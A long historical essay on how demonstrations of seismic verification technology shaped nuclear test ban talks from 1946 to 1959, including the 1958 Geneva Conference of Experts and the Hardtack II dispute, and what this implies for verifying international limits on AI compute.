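# How demonstrations of verification technology affected arms control agreements, and whether they could do the same for AI

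## What a verification system has to show

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, test or deploy. Verification means using monitoring data and other evidence to judge whether a party is keeping an agreement. It matters because a state that gives up a weapon while its rival cheats may be worse off than if neither had signed. The longest argument about verification was over nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened formal talks on a test ban in 1958, and governments then disagreed for decades about whether instruments could tell a hidden underground explosion from an earthquake.

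People who want international limits on artificial intelligence now take from that history the lesson that agreement follows once engineers show that a monitoring method works, and that nobody has to persuade governments separately to want one. The hardware firm Amodo comes close to this view in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which credits verification technologies with having "enabled extraordinary international coordination on nuclear development". Amodo builds monitoring equipment for AI data centres, so it has a stake in whether this view is right. Its two models are Project Vela, an American programme of seismic research that began in 1959, and the Joint Verification Experiment, which American and Soviet teams carried out in 1988. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that the political feasibility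 of AI agreements "can hinge on" whether states can check compliance.

"Enabled" could mean three things. The first is that demonstration was necessary, so that states would have signed nothing without it. A single treaty that governments signed before anyone had shown how to monitor it would count against this. The second, much stronger claim is that demonstration was sufficient, so that showing a method worked would lead to a treaty. The evidence against this would be a method that the governments involved knew to work, but that produced no agreement for years. AI engineers can leave out persuasion only if this second claim is true. The third is that demonstration only made agreement easier, by bringing it forward, widening its terms or winning over some opponents. No single case can settle this claim, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The best evidence for it would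 be a government that changed its terms soon after a result, in the direction the result supported. Even then, the wish for a treaty may have led to the demonstration, since governments that already want a treaty are the most likely to fund experiments.

Proposals for verifying AI agreements would monitor compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Training makes a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers against large amounts of data. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists compute, algorithms and data as the main inputs to AI progress and argues that a lasting halt would have to address all three, since advances in one could offset limits on another. People can copy algorithms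 and data and send them across a border, but chips are scarce physical objects, which is why *If you can't trust then verify* compares them to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that every nuclear bomb needs. The comparison is limited because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. An inspector who has counted them still has to find out what they are doing, for example whether they are running inference rather than training. Proposed tools for this include network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data passing between computers, and recomputation, which repeats a sample of the declared work on trusted machines.

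### Controls first or a ban first

Before there was any monitoring method to argue about, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over whether controls or a ban on atomic weapons should come first. On 14 June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan for the international control of atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer five days later. Smith, the US ambassador in Moscow, reported by telegram that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes the next eleven years as an impasse in which Washington wanted a working control mechanism before any political agreement and Moscow wanted to ban the bomb first.

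Each order suited the side that proposed it. The United States had the only bombs, and Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, denounced Baruch's plan as a device for preserving that monopoly. A ban without controls would have eliminated the American arsenal without preventing a secret Soviet programme. Stalin had already started such a programme, a crash effort to build the bomb, in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a commentary on Stalin's papers.

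In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet position looked like opposition to any verification. Within weeks Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but this did not lead to an agreement. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on 31 December, and by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *International control*, the Baruch Plan had failed. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American ones. Gromyko was a participant writing in hindsight, but his account fits the Soviet crash programme to build a bomb. If he was right, no verification instrument, however good, could have saved the 1946 talks.

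According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), Soviet negotiators argued that inspections without a prior treaty commitment would help American espionage, while Western governments feared that a closed society could test in secret and pull ahead. The Soviet complaint was partly a bargaining tactic, but it had substance. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) shows that American officials did see inspection as a way to open up Soviet society, and quotes Nikita Khrushchev's admission in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." A government in that situation may object to an inspection method because it works, and better proof that inspectors can find what they are looking for does not ease its fear of what else they will see.

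### Why testing came first

According to Barth, both sides were searching by the mid-1950s for a small, manageable first step, and fallout drew their attention to a test ban. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded Bravo, a hydrogen bomb with a yield of 15 megatons (the energy of 15 million tons of TNT), at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The yield was more than twice what its designers expected, and radioactive debris fell well outside the restricted area. According to official figures in Schmalberger's *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1991), it contaminated 28 Americans and 236 Marshall Islanders. It also contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. A month later Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for an immediate standstill in testing. In May President Eisenhower told his National Security Council that accepting a moratorium could put the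 Russians in a difficult position, though he was reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests. The demand for a ban in this episode came from fear of fallout, not from a monitoring method.

In 1956 the Soviet Union offered a test ban as a separate measure and dismissed the need for international verification. The United States refused, partly because it considered verification indispensable and partly, Schmalberger writes, because it was pursuing military superiority and a halt in testing might have let the Soviet Union catch up. In June 1957 the Soviet delegation in London accepted control posts (staffed monitoring stations) on Soviet territory and a British suggestion that technical experts study how to monitor a ban. The Soviet Union made these large concessions before anyone had shown that such posts would work.

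Detecting nuclear tests became harder in September 1957, when the United States fired Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton device, under the Nevada desert. It was the first underground nuclear explosion to keep all its radioactive products in the ground. American weapons scientists had developed the technique because of concern about fallout, but containing the fallout also removed the most obvious trace of a test. Monitors would have to detect explosions by the seismic waves they produced.

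### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Richards and Zavales divide that job into four steps: detecting a signal, locating its source, identifying the source, and estimating the yield.

Detection means picking a signal out of background noise. For a seismometer, that noise includes ground movement caused by wind, ocean waves and rush-hour traffic. By the 1980s, detection was the easy part. In July 1985, an array of instruments in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet explosion of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress.

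Seismologists locate the source using the P wave, a pulse of compression that travels through the Earth's deep interior much as sound travels through air, and arrives before the other seismic waves. Stations at different distances record it at different times, and an analyst with enough arrival times can calculate where it started. The analyst must first work out which signals came from the same event, because grouping the wrong ones will give a location for an event that never happened. This is difficult because about ten earthquakes a day produce waves comparable in size to Rainier's, so each station records many candidates.

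Analysts first use an event's location to identify it. More than 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union could be identified as earthquakes because they were too deep for an explosion or in an implausible place for one. For the rest, analysts examine the seismic waves. An explosion pushes outwards about equally in every direction, so it produces mostly compression waves. An earthquake happens when two blocks of crust slip past each other, which produces strong shear waves, in which the rock moves at right angles to the direction of travel. No single test is completely reliable, so analysts apply several in turn. Quarry blasts are harder than earthquakes to distinguish from nuclear tests because they are also explosions. Identifying an event requires a clearer signal than detecting it, so the smallest event a network can identify is always larger than the smallest it can detect.

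Yield comes last, by way of seismic magnitude. Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of ground motion: after correction for distance, each whole unit stands for a tenfold increase in the size of the wave. Seismologists convert it to yield by fitting a line through explosions whose yield they already know. For a typical explosion in wet tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash, at the Nevada test site, Richards and Zavales give

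m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

and for part of the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan,

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

where m is the magnitude, Y the yield in kilotons and log the logarithm to base 10. A 10-kiloton explosion therefore has a magnitude of about 4.7 in Nevada and 5.2 in Kazakhstan. In the other direction, a magnitude of 4.75 means roughly 10 kilotons at the American site and only 2.5 at the Soviet one. The two sites differ in how efficiently the rock around the device turns the explosion into seismic waves, and in how much the waves weaken on their way out. An analyst who applied the Nevada line to a Soviet test would overestimate its yield several times over.

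The number of earthquakes rises steeply as magnitude falls. According to American figures from 1962, the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and about 170 above 4.0. On the Nevada line, lowering the threshold from 4.75 to 4.0 lowers the detectable yield from 10 kilotons to a little over 1, but it also more than quadruples the number of earthquakes that monitors have to distinguish from explosions. Small explosions are also easier to hide, either among industrial blasts or by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to weaken its signal.

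### Capability and adequacy

Seismologists can say what size of explosion a given network will detect and identify, and with what probability, but they cannot determine from seismology whether that is good enough for a treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment argued in 1988 that no treaty is verifiable or unverifiable in itself, because the standard depends on how much a person expects to gain from the treaty, how likely they think cheating is, and how much a successful violation would matter. It compared the problem to an agreement that keeps each party on its own side of a frozen river. How thin the ice must be to stop someone crossing depends on how deep the water is and what lies on the far bank. A complete ban makes this judgement unavoidable, because every network has some explosion size below which it cannot confidently detect and identify tests. Supporters therefore have to argue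 that tests below that size would do less harm than the treaty does good.

In April 1958 a White House panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, together with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. The panel also went beyond this technical question and judged that a test ban carried small risks for the United States and large political advantages. Opponents quickly pointed out that it had no diplomats or political scientists among its members. Politicians in Washington later disagreed about how reliable a verification system had to be, which more data about seismometers would not have settled. Christian Herter, who became secretary of state in 1959, would have accepted an imperfect system because he thought the chance of exposure would discourage cheating, while conservative Republicans in the Senate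 demanded a foolproof one.

Some writers go further and treat the whole verification debate as a pretext. Schmalberger thinks it can conceal a lack of political will. *The politics of verification*, which deals with later talks, argues that opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties of monitoring, and that the main obstacle to further limits was the reluctance of several US administrations to face the underlying question about testing. That cannot be true of every doubter. In 1988 experts still put the lowest threshold that could be reliably verified anywhere between 1 and 10 kilotons, because they disagreed about what access a treaty could secure, how much high-frequency recordings would help, and how much the risk of discovery would deter Moscow. When the data improve, sincere doubters should give some ground, while people who object to the treaty itself will find a new reason,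 so their responses offer a rough way to tell them apart.

### Four kinds of evidence that a method works

The kind of evidence a doubter sees also matters. The easiest to produce is an estimate on paper. Bethe's panel had only one underground explosion to reason from, Rainier, and the experts who met in Geneva that summer had no more. Anyone can dispute the inputs of such a calculation, sometimes with good reason. Before the 1962 revision, American estimates of Soviet earthquakes, extrapolated from the records of 1932 and 1936, were two to four times too high.

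A joint experiment lets both sides watch the measurement. In the 1980s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site, and Soviet crews set off chemical explosions of known size nearby. One station detected a 0.01-kiloton explosion from 255 kilometres away. It is harder for a government to dismiss such a result as propaganda when its own people took part. But the result came from one place, and seismologists continued to disagree about how far it held for the rest of the Soviet Union. AI has had a small experiment of this type. In a demonstration described in Lawfare, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic showed how several parties could inspect a piece of code and then run it on data they did not want to reveal to one another. Unlike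 rival states, these three organisations were willing partners.

Some evidence stays secret. A government that can detect violations with its own equipment may feel safe enough to sign an agreement, but it cannot use this evidence to persuade a sceptical legislature or a foreign government without revealing the capability. Evidence can also fail to reach the people debating an agreement. In February 1962 the United States announced that it had detected a Soviet underground test, and supporters of a ban welcomed the speed of the detection. Few if any of them knew that six American stations and a Swedish one had recorded another one in October 1961. Lists of Soviet tests did not generally include the 1961 test until the 1980s.

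An operating network is the most convincing demonstration. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that some years of routine recording would end many disputes about hypothetical networks, because everyone would know how noisy each site was and how well seismic waves crossed the terrain. It suggested starting with a ban on tests above 10 kilotons, building a network able to monitor tests down to 1 or 2 kilotons, and lowering the limit as experience grew. But a network inside another country needs that country's consent, which usually means the treaty has to come first. Richards and Zavales find that seismic monitoring improved most after the partial test ban of 1963, when Americans were recording real Soviet tests from outside the Soviet Union. The worldwide system of about 170 control posts that the Geneva experts recommended in 1958 was never built.

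## The 1958 Geneva Conference of Experts

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. It had finished an intensive series of tests nine days earlier, and the United States was a few weeks from starting its own, so the offer required little of Moscow and put Washington in an awkward position. Eisenhower dismissed it as a gimmick but still needed a reply. In a *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* on 8 April, he proposed that both sides put technicians to work at once on the controls that a disarmament agreement would need.

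### Advice from Bethe's panel

According to Time, the proposal for a joint study was based on a new finding by Eisenhower's science advisers that inspection was feasible, though not foolproof. Hans Bethe's panel did the detailed work, finishing at the end of March. In its report to the National Security Council, the panel asked for about 70 observation stations in the Soviet Union and China, immediate access for mobile teams to suspicious sites, and occasional flights over both countries. Richards and Zavales attribute a much lower figure to the panel, 24 stations in the Soviet Union.

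*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (Lay, 1958) circulated the panel's appendices, which contain the numbers behind this request. About 2,500 earthquakes a year in the two countries produced signals as strong as those from a 1-kiloton explosion. With the proposed stations, seismologists could recognise some 88 per cent of them as earthquakes, and inspectors would have to investigate the other 300 or so. If monitors ignored anything weaker than the signal from a 5-kiloton explosion, inspectors would need to visit the sites of only about 35 events a year.

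The panel was more cautious about politics than later accounts suggest. It did not consider whether the United States should stop testing, and its members could not agree whether a halt would help or hurt the country's military position. The endorsement of a halt came instead from the President's Science Advisory Committee, one of the four bodies with members on the panel. The committee concluded in April that a halt after that summer's tests would preserve an American technical lead.

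The panel considered deliberate evasion in its appendices, though Edward Teller, the physicist who led the scientific opposition to a ban, complained that it had ignored the subject. In one appendix, Bethe and the physicist Harold Brown estimated that a government could make a 10-kiloton underground test look like a 1-kiloton one by setting it off in a large cavity or soft ground.

### Two readings of one sentence

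Khrushchev at first refused a technical meeting, arguing that ending tests was a political matter, not a scientific one. On 28 April Eisenhower answered that technical studies would make it easier to reach the agreement Khrushchev said he wanted. He called them "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect."

Richards and Zavales explain that the two governments understood this differently. Soviet officials thought Eisenhower meant that the experts would settle the formalities of a treaty that was now certain. American officials thought the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet reading was natural, since putting a decision into effect implies that it has already been made. Eisenhower had also said that if the practical details were worked out beforehand, an agreement could begin to operate soon after ratification.

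Khrushchev accepted on 9 May. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* of 24 May 1958, Eisenhower welcomed the acceptance but said the study was "without prejudice" to either side's position on the timing of disarmament measures and the links between them. This let the conference meet without the two sides agreeing on what would follow if it succeeded.

### Who went to Geneva

The conference ran from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The West sent a single team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations, though the three smaller ones mostly read papers that the Soviets had apparently written.

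In public, Washington treated the conference as a scientific meeting. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told reporters on 10 June that he saw no need to give the American experts political guidance. In private, he said that they would need a good deal of it, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* on the choice of a chairman. The three American delegates, all physicists, reflected the American debate over a test ban. Barth describes Ernest Lawrence as an opponent, Robert Bacher as a moderate supporter and the chairman, James Fisk, as neutral. Lawrence fell ill during the conference, went home and died soon afterwards. About a dozen physicists and seismologists advised the delegates, but the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers.

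The Soviet chairman, the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, came with a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, who sat on the Soviet Foreign Ministry's governing board (the collegium). The delegation could therefore bargain, and it tried to do so before the scientific discussions began. According to Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, the Soviets spent the first two days pressing the West to agree that testing should stop if the conference succeeded. The West refused, and the Soviets gave way after a day's delay, which Scoville assumed they used to get instructions. Scoville was a CIA official who had sat on Bethe's panel, so his account gives an American view of the bargaining, but the two sides' positions on this point were clear.

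### What the experts could agree on

The experts considered explosions in the air, under water, at very high altitude and underground. For most of these they had several methods, which could compensate for each other's weaknesses.

An explosion in the air produces a pressure wave that sensitive microphones can detect from far away. The Soviets presented theoretical estimates of the detection range. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real nuclear tests and found that the practical range was much shorter. The Soviets accepted their figures with few changes. The experts agreed that, with enough listening posts, this acoustic method would locate a 1-kiloton explosion up to an altitude of at least 30 kilometres. It could not always distinguish an explosion from a meteor or a volcanic eruption.

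Radioactive debris could settle that question because it shows that an explosion was nuclear. Posts on the ground, 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart, could collect debris from a 1-kiloton explosion 5 to 20 days later, but would give only a rough idea of its location. An aircraft sent to the right area could collect a better sample within two to five days. The Soviet delegation insisted for weeks that aircraft were unnecessary. Scoville put this down to fear of spying, and recalled that Western delegates privately assured the Soviets that the West's reasons for wanting flights were purely technical. The Soviets had reason to doubt this, since the papers that Lay circulated in March describe better intelligence on other Soviet activities as a "bonus" of having stations and inspection teams inside the country. The Soviets finally agreed that a country's own aircraft would fly over its territory,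 on routes fixed in advance and with foreign observers aboard.

The gamma rays from an explosion on or above the ground also produce a pulse of radio waves, which instruments can detect at long range. Beyond about 1,000 kilometres, the pulse is hard to tell from lightning. The two sides also argued about whether a cheater could suppress the pulse by shielding the bomb. Sound travels very well in the oceans, so even small underwater explosions could be detected 10,000 kilometres away.

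None of the experts reported experience of detecting tests more than 30 kilometres up. The Soviets favoured satellites carrying radiation detectors. The West wanted equal attention for methods that detect disturbances in the upper atmosphere. Some of these methods used radio equipment that Scoville thought the Soviets feared as an intelligence tool. An informal meeting on the wording was meant to take a few minutes, but it lasted more than ten hours and ended without agreement. The experts eventually described several methods without recommending any.

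That left deep underground explosions, which only seismic waves could reveal.

### The first-motion test

The experts accepted only one way of telling such an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards on every side, so the P wave should first move the ground up at every station. An earthquake pushes outwards in two opposite quarters and pulls inwards in the other two, so at some stations the ground should first move down.

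A clear downward movement at a single station is therefore almost certain proof of an earthquake. Upward movement at every station is much weaker evidence of an explosion, because all the stations that recorded an earthquake may happen to lie in quarters where the ground moved up. More stations make this less likely. If half of all directions show a downward movement, the chance that five independently placed stations all miss it is (1/2)^5, or about 3 per cent. Real networks miss it more often, because background noise can hide the first movement of a weak signal. The conference adopted a Western conclusion that at least five stations with strong signals would be needed around an event to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes.

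This test also explains why the West would not rely on stations run by the monitored state. The Soviets maintained that existing earthquake observatories could do much of the monitoring for underground explosions. Western experts replied that, at most stations, someone could reverse the record by switching a few wires, making an upward movement look like a downward one. Since one downward movement is enough to classify an event as an earthquake, a government that controlled a few nearby stations could pass off its own explosion as an earthquake.

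### Three designs for a network

Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to pick up the sound of explosions in the atmosphere. His delegation also wanted a system that worked for explosions as small as 1 kiloton. The proposed network was too sparse to do this underground, because it would never have five stations close enough to record a clear first motion from an explosion of that size. Existing seismic stations could not fill the gap. Western delegates estimated that those stations could identify only 5 per cent of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more, 50 per cent at 5 kilotons or more, and 90 per cent at 20 kilotons or more.

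Two American physicists, Harold Brown of the Livermore weapons laboratory and Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, worked out what a network would need to monitor explosions down to 1 kiloton. They required five clear first motions and the identification of 90 per cent of events, and arrived at about 650 stations worldwide. The Americans presented this as a study, not a formal proposal, and Fedorov indicated that the Soviet Union would not accept such a system.

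The head of the British team, William Penney, offered a compromise based on 5 kilotons. He suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, each with a small array of about ten seismic instruments, and ten ships to listen for tests in the air and the sea. Between 100 and 110 of the posts would stand on continents and the rest on islands. The posts would be about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake-prone areas and further apart elsewhere. Penney expected his system to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more, but only a small percentage of those near 1 kiloton. The Soviets calculated that 130 posts would be enough, but accepted the Western number just before the conference ended.

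The number of stations fell from 650 to about 170 because the experts stopped asking for reliable identification at 1 kiloton. The instruments had not improved during those weeks. Relaxing the requirement made agreement possible, but it was in effect a governmental decision about how much undetected testing a treaty could tolerate, treated as a technical setting in the design.

The remaining 10 per cent of events at 5 kilotons and above would need inspection. The Soviets estimated that there would be 20 of these a year and the Americans estimated 100, and the final report gave a range of 20 to 100. The network could locate an event only to within about five miles, so each inspection might have to cover nearly 80 square miles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* (1958) noted that this was larger than Baltimore.

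### One explosion

All the underground figures depended on a single nuclear test, Rainier, and how far away it could be detected was disputed. The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that seismographs had detected it no further than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away. After protests from scientists, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a recording in Alaska. Richards and Zavales note that the Alaskan record contains many other signals of similar size within 24 hours, so an analyst who did not know when to look could hardly have picked out the test.

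One test also cannot show how the signal grows with yield. According to Lay's appendices, records of quarry blasts suggested that ground motion increases as the 1.2 power of the energy released, while theory suggested the square root. For an explosion ten times as large as Rainier, the signal would be about 16 times as strong under the first rule but only about 3 times as strong under the second. The choice of rule therefore affects estimates of how many earthquakes monitors might confuse with explosions of a given size. The Air Force report in the appendices used the first rule for its estimate. Bethe and Brown pointed out that this rule had to fail somewhere, since it implied that by about 100 kilotons all the bomb's energy would become seismic waves. They called for further nuclear tests to find the true relation.

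In Geneva the Soviets argued that theory and data from TNT explosions could fill the gap, and the Americans replied that the Rainier measurements were too inconsistent to extrapolate. Scoville recalled a Soviet Nobel laureate, Semenov, telling the conference that some experimental evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories. But according to Scoville, the Rainier data gradually convinced the Soviets that telling explosions from earthquakes was harder than they had claimed. As a result, they were prepared to accept a larger and more intrusive system.

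Scoville counted three Soviet political concessions: the sampling flights, the 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet soil, each with at least 30 people, and the principle of inspecting suspicious sites. He concluded that the Soviets wanted an agreed report badly enough to give way whenever the West held to a sound technical position. If he was right, they accepted the evidence mainly because they already wanted agreement.

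### Who would order an inspection

The experts did not settle what would trigger an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious unidentified event to be inspected, while the Soviets wanted the treaty's control commission to decide each case separately, with a veto for every member.

Monitoring underground tests depended on on-site inspection, because the first-motion test could identify earthquakes but could not prove that an event was a nuclear explosion. After the Rainier test, all the solid radioactive products lay in a shell of rock about 55 feet in radius, 800 feet from the nearest surface. The Americans could not distinguish surface rocks moved by the explosion from those moved by past earthquakes. Inspectors would have to look for roads, fresh excavations or mine shafts, and then drill in the right place. A state that could veto their visit could always claim that the event was an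 earthquake. The Soviet Union's acceptance of inspection in principle was therefore worth little until the veto question was settled, and Scoville's favourable verdict was conditional on a treaty that protected inspection.

The final report also gave little attention to deliberate concealment underground, although the idea was not new. Bethe and Brown's appendix had raised it, and shortly before the conference a Senate committee under Hubert Humphrey had asked 31 American seismologists how they would hide a test. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the seismologists suggested testing beside a busy mine, testing in Antarctic ice, and wiring the bomb to a seismograph so that a large earthquake would set it off.

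### From the report to a moratorium

The experts agreed unanimously that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, with the capabilities and limitations their report described. As the talks neared their end, State Department officials had warned Dulles that decisions on testing could not wait. On 22 August, the day after the conference closed, Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) that effective supervision of a ban "would be technically possible", but did not mention the limitations.

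Eisenhower offered to open negotiations on 31 October and to stop American tests for a year from that date, provided that the Soviet Union did not resume its own. He would extend the halt one year at a time if the inspection system was working and there was progress on other major arms control measures. Advances in seismology could not satisfy the second condition. Khrushchev objected to the time limit and the conditions, but accepted the date. All three nuclear powers tested extensively in the remaining weeks. The Soviet Union fired two more tests on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had begun. Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but did not do so. The resulting moratorium lasted until the Soviet Union abruptly resumed testing in August 1961 (Jacobson and Stein 1966, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*).

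The conference deserves some of the credit for this pause. It gave Eisenhower a reason to negotiate that his own sceptics found hard to dismiss, and Richards and Zavales write that his government felt compelled to respond in public. But the Soviet offer to stop testing and the pressure over fallout both came before the conference. The moratorium also began before anyone had built a single one of the control posts that were supposed to make a limit safe. The United States had some protection from a ring of Air Force listening stations around the Soviet Union, which, by the estimates in papers that Lay circulated, could identify at least 90 per cent of ordinary atmospheric tests of 10 kilotons or more. The stations could not identify underground tests, and the same papers advised against revealing the network to other countries.

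Supporters of a ban saw the report as a model for diplomacy. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, hoped that scientists of different political backgrounds could agree on an international problem stated in scientific terms. Teller and other critics thought that the Soviet Union had manoeuvred the United States towards a test ban and won a propaganda victory. They complained that the delegates had not stressed the limits of the system enough and had ignored cheating. Teller compared secret testing to bootlegging, and thought that the bootlegger had a much easier task than the police.

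Scoville disagreed with Teller. Many American delegates had suspected before the conference that the Soviets wanted a system they could evade, but Scoville reported that every Western representative he had spoken to about it no longer did. He argued that a government planning to cheat would have welcomed the Western offer of a less sensitive network, while the Soviets had pressed for one that could detect 1-kiloton explosions. He thought they would openly abandon an agreement rather than risk being caught violating it, as they later did with the moratorium. But the Soviets had also asked for too few posts to provide the sensitivity they wanted, which weakens his argument. Scoville had also taken a position before the conference, arguing in March, as the CIA member of Bethe's panel, that far fewer stations, backed by inspection teams, would deter cheating.

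Teller was right about the gap in the report. But his comparison works only if police must catch every bootlegger, and Scoville argued that a government would not take even a moderate risk of exposure. Later analysis supports the experts on the engineering. Richards and Zavales estimate that the experts' network, if built, would have performed about ten times better than the United States was asking for by 1963.

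The diplomats met on 31 October and argued about the agenda for three weeks before going ahead without one. They also disagreed over the word "discontinuance" in the conference's name, which the Soviets took to mean a permanent end to tests and the West took to mean a suspension. The Soviet Union proposed a treaty of five short articles that relied on the experts' network. The Western delegates rejected it because it specified no organisation to run the network, no sanctions for violators and no other disarmament measures. By the December recess the Soviets had agreed to include a control commission, but the two sides still disagreed about who would sit on it. On 5 January 1959 the US delegation returned with seismic data from American tests in October, known as Hardtack II, which suggested that the experts had underestimated the difficulty of monitoring underground tests.

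## The 1959 dispute over new seismic data and hidden explosions

Hardtack II gave the United States its first chance to check the Geneva experts' estimates against underground explosions other than Rainier. Historians count the tests differently. Richards and Zavales, like Jacobson and Stein, list eight underground explosions and say that only two, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons), produced records good enough for judging a monitoring system. Barth lists seven, says that five produced significant seismic waves, and puts Blanca at 22 kilotons. They may differ partly over which records were usable, since American scientists also used a 72-ton explosion, Tamalpais, to work out how signals grow with yield. The evidence was thin on either count, and Rainier, Logan and Blanca all went off in the same kind of rock at the same site.

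### Why the estimates changed

American seismologists lowered their estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. The 1958 estimate was an average of readings from seven nearby stations, which evidently read high. For Blanca and Logan, those seven stations gave magnitudes of 5.0 and 4.6, while the average over 17 stations was 4.8 and 4.4. The 1958 average also left out three stations at similar distances that had not detected Rainier. Leaving out such stations raises the average, because the ones that remain are those where a weak signal happened to come through strongly.

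They also found it harder than expected to tell whether the ground first moved up or down. They now required this first movement to be at least three times as large as the background noise, whereas the Geneva experts had assumed that twice as large was enough.

Even a slight drop in an explosion's magnitude greatly increases the number of earthquakes of comparable size, so these seemingly small corrections mattered. The change to Rainier was less than half the stated margin of error, and the scientists who first briefed the Western diplomats did not think the findings very significant. But on 5 January 1959 James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, told Tsarapkin that the experts' network would identify 90 per cent of events only down to about 20 kilotons, not 5.

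Three weeks later Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist who had led the analysis, gave a Senate subcommittee even worse figures. He expected 700 to 3,000 ambiguous earthquakes a year equivalent to 5 kilotons or more, compared with the Geneva experts' estimate of 20 to 100. According to Richards and Zavales, he placed 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China (Jacobson and Stein give 100 to 600). Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s it was clear that the true number for those two countries was about zero.

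Romney's errors all made a test ban look harder to verify. He thought that about 20,000 earthquakes a year exceeded magnitude 4, but the modern figure is about 7,500. He thought a dense network would reliably detect events only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5, but fewer stations could have reached 3 to 3.5. He also overestimated the yield that corresponded to each magnitude. These errors need not imply bad faith, because seismologists knew very little about small earthquakes. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told Congress in April 1960 that good records of them existed only for California and New Zealand. He said that the uncertainty in the worldwide count was larger than the whole change that Hardtack II had caused, and that Americans had probably made too much of the new data.

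Eisenhower was reportedly furious at the news but decided that his government could not hide it. Western diplomats told Tsarapkin that if they suppressed the data and it leaked, they could not defend themselves before Congress or Parliament. Tsarapkin replied that the West wanted to wreck the conference or create openings for its spies. For most of 1959, the Soviet government refused to let its scientists discuss the data.

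The suspicion had a practical basis. In December 1958 the West had proposed that inspectors should visit the site of every unidentified event equivalent to 5 kilotons or more, and a fifth of the smaller ones. Under that rule, each extra ambiguous earthquake on Soviet territory meant another visit by foreigners. A panel under Lloyd Berkner, which Eisenhower's science adviser James Killian had appointed to look for ways of restoring the network's performance, estimated the annual number of unidentified earthquakes on land worldwide:

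| Basis of the estimate | 5 kt and above | 10 kt and above | 20 kt and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts, August 1958 | 20–100 | not given | not given |
| Same network, Hardtack II data | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| Same network with available improvements | 300 | 40 | 15 |

The panel reported in March 1959 that better equipment and analysis could solve most of the problems raised by the Hardtack II data. Each control post could have 100 seismometers instead of 10, and analysts could use other signs besides first motion. Unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones could identify 98 per cent of events equivalent to 1 kiloton. The panel also asked for about $18 million a year for seismology, which had been receiving about $0.7 million. The government provided the money, much of it through Project Vela. The Hardtack II data therefore made monitoring a ban more expensive but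 not impossible, while the possibility of muffling an explosion was harder to address.

### How a cavity muffles an explosion

Edward Teller, now director of the Livermore laboratory, wanted to convince Eisenhower's science advisers that a clever government could evade the experts' network. He asked scientists at Livermore and RAND for methods. They suggested setting off a bomb inside a huge porous eggshell, or in a container that would expand like a lung. Shortly before the advisers' visit in January 1959, the RAND physicist Albert Latter returned to a simpler idea, the underground cavity. Bethe had told the Geneva experts that a cavity would not muffle an explosion, but Latter calculated that a large enough one would.

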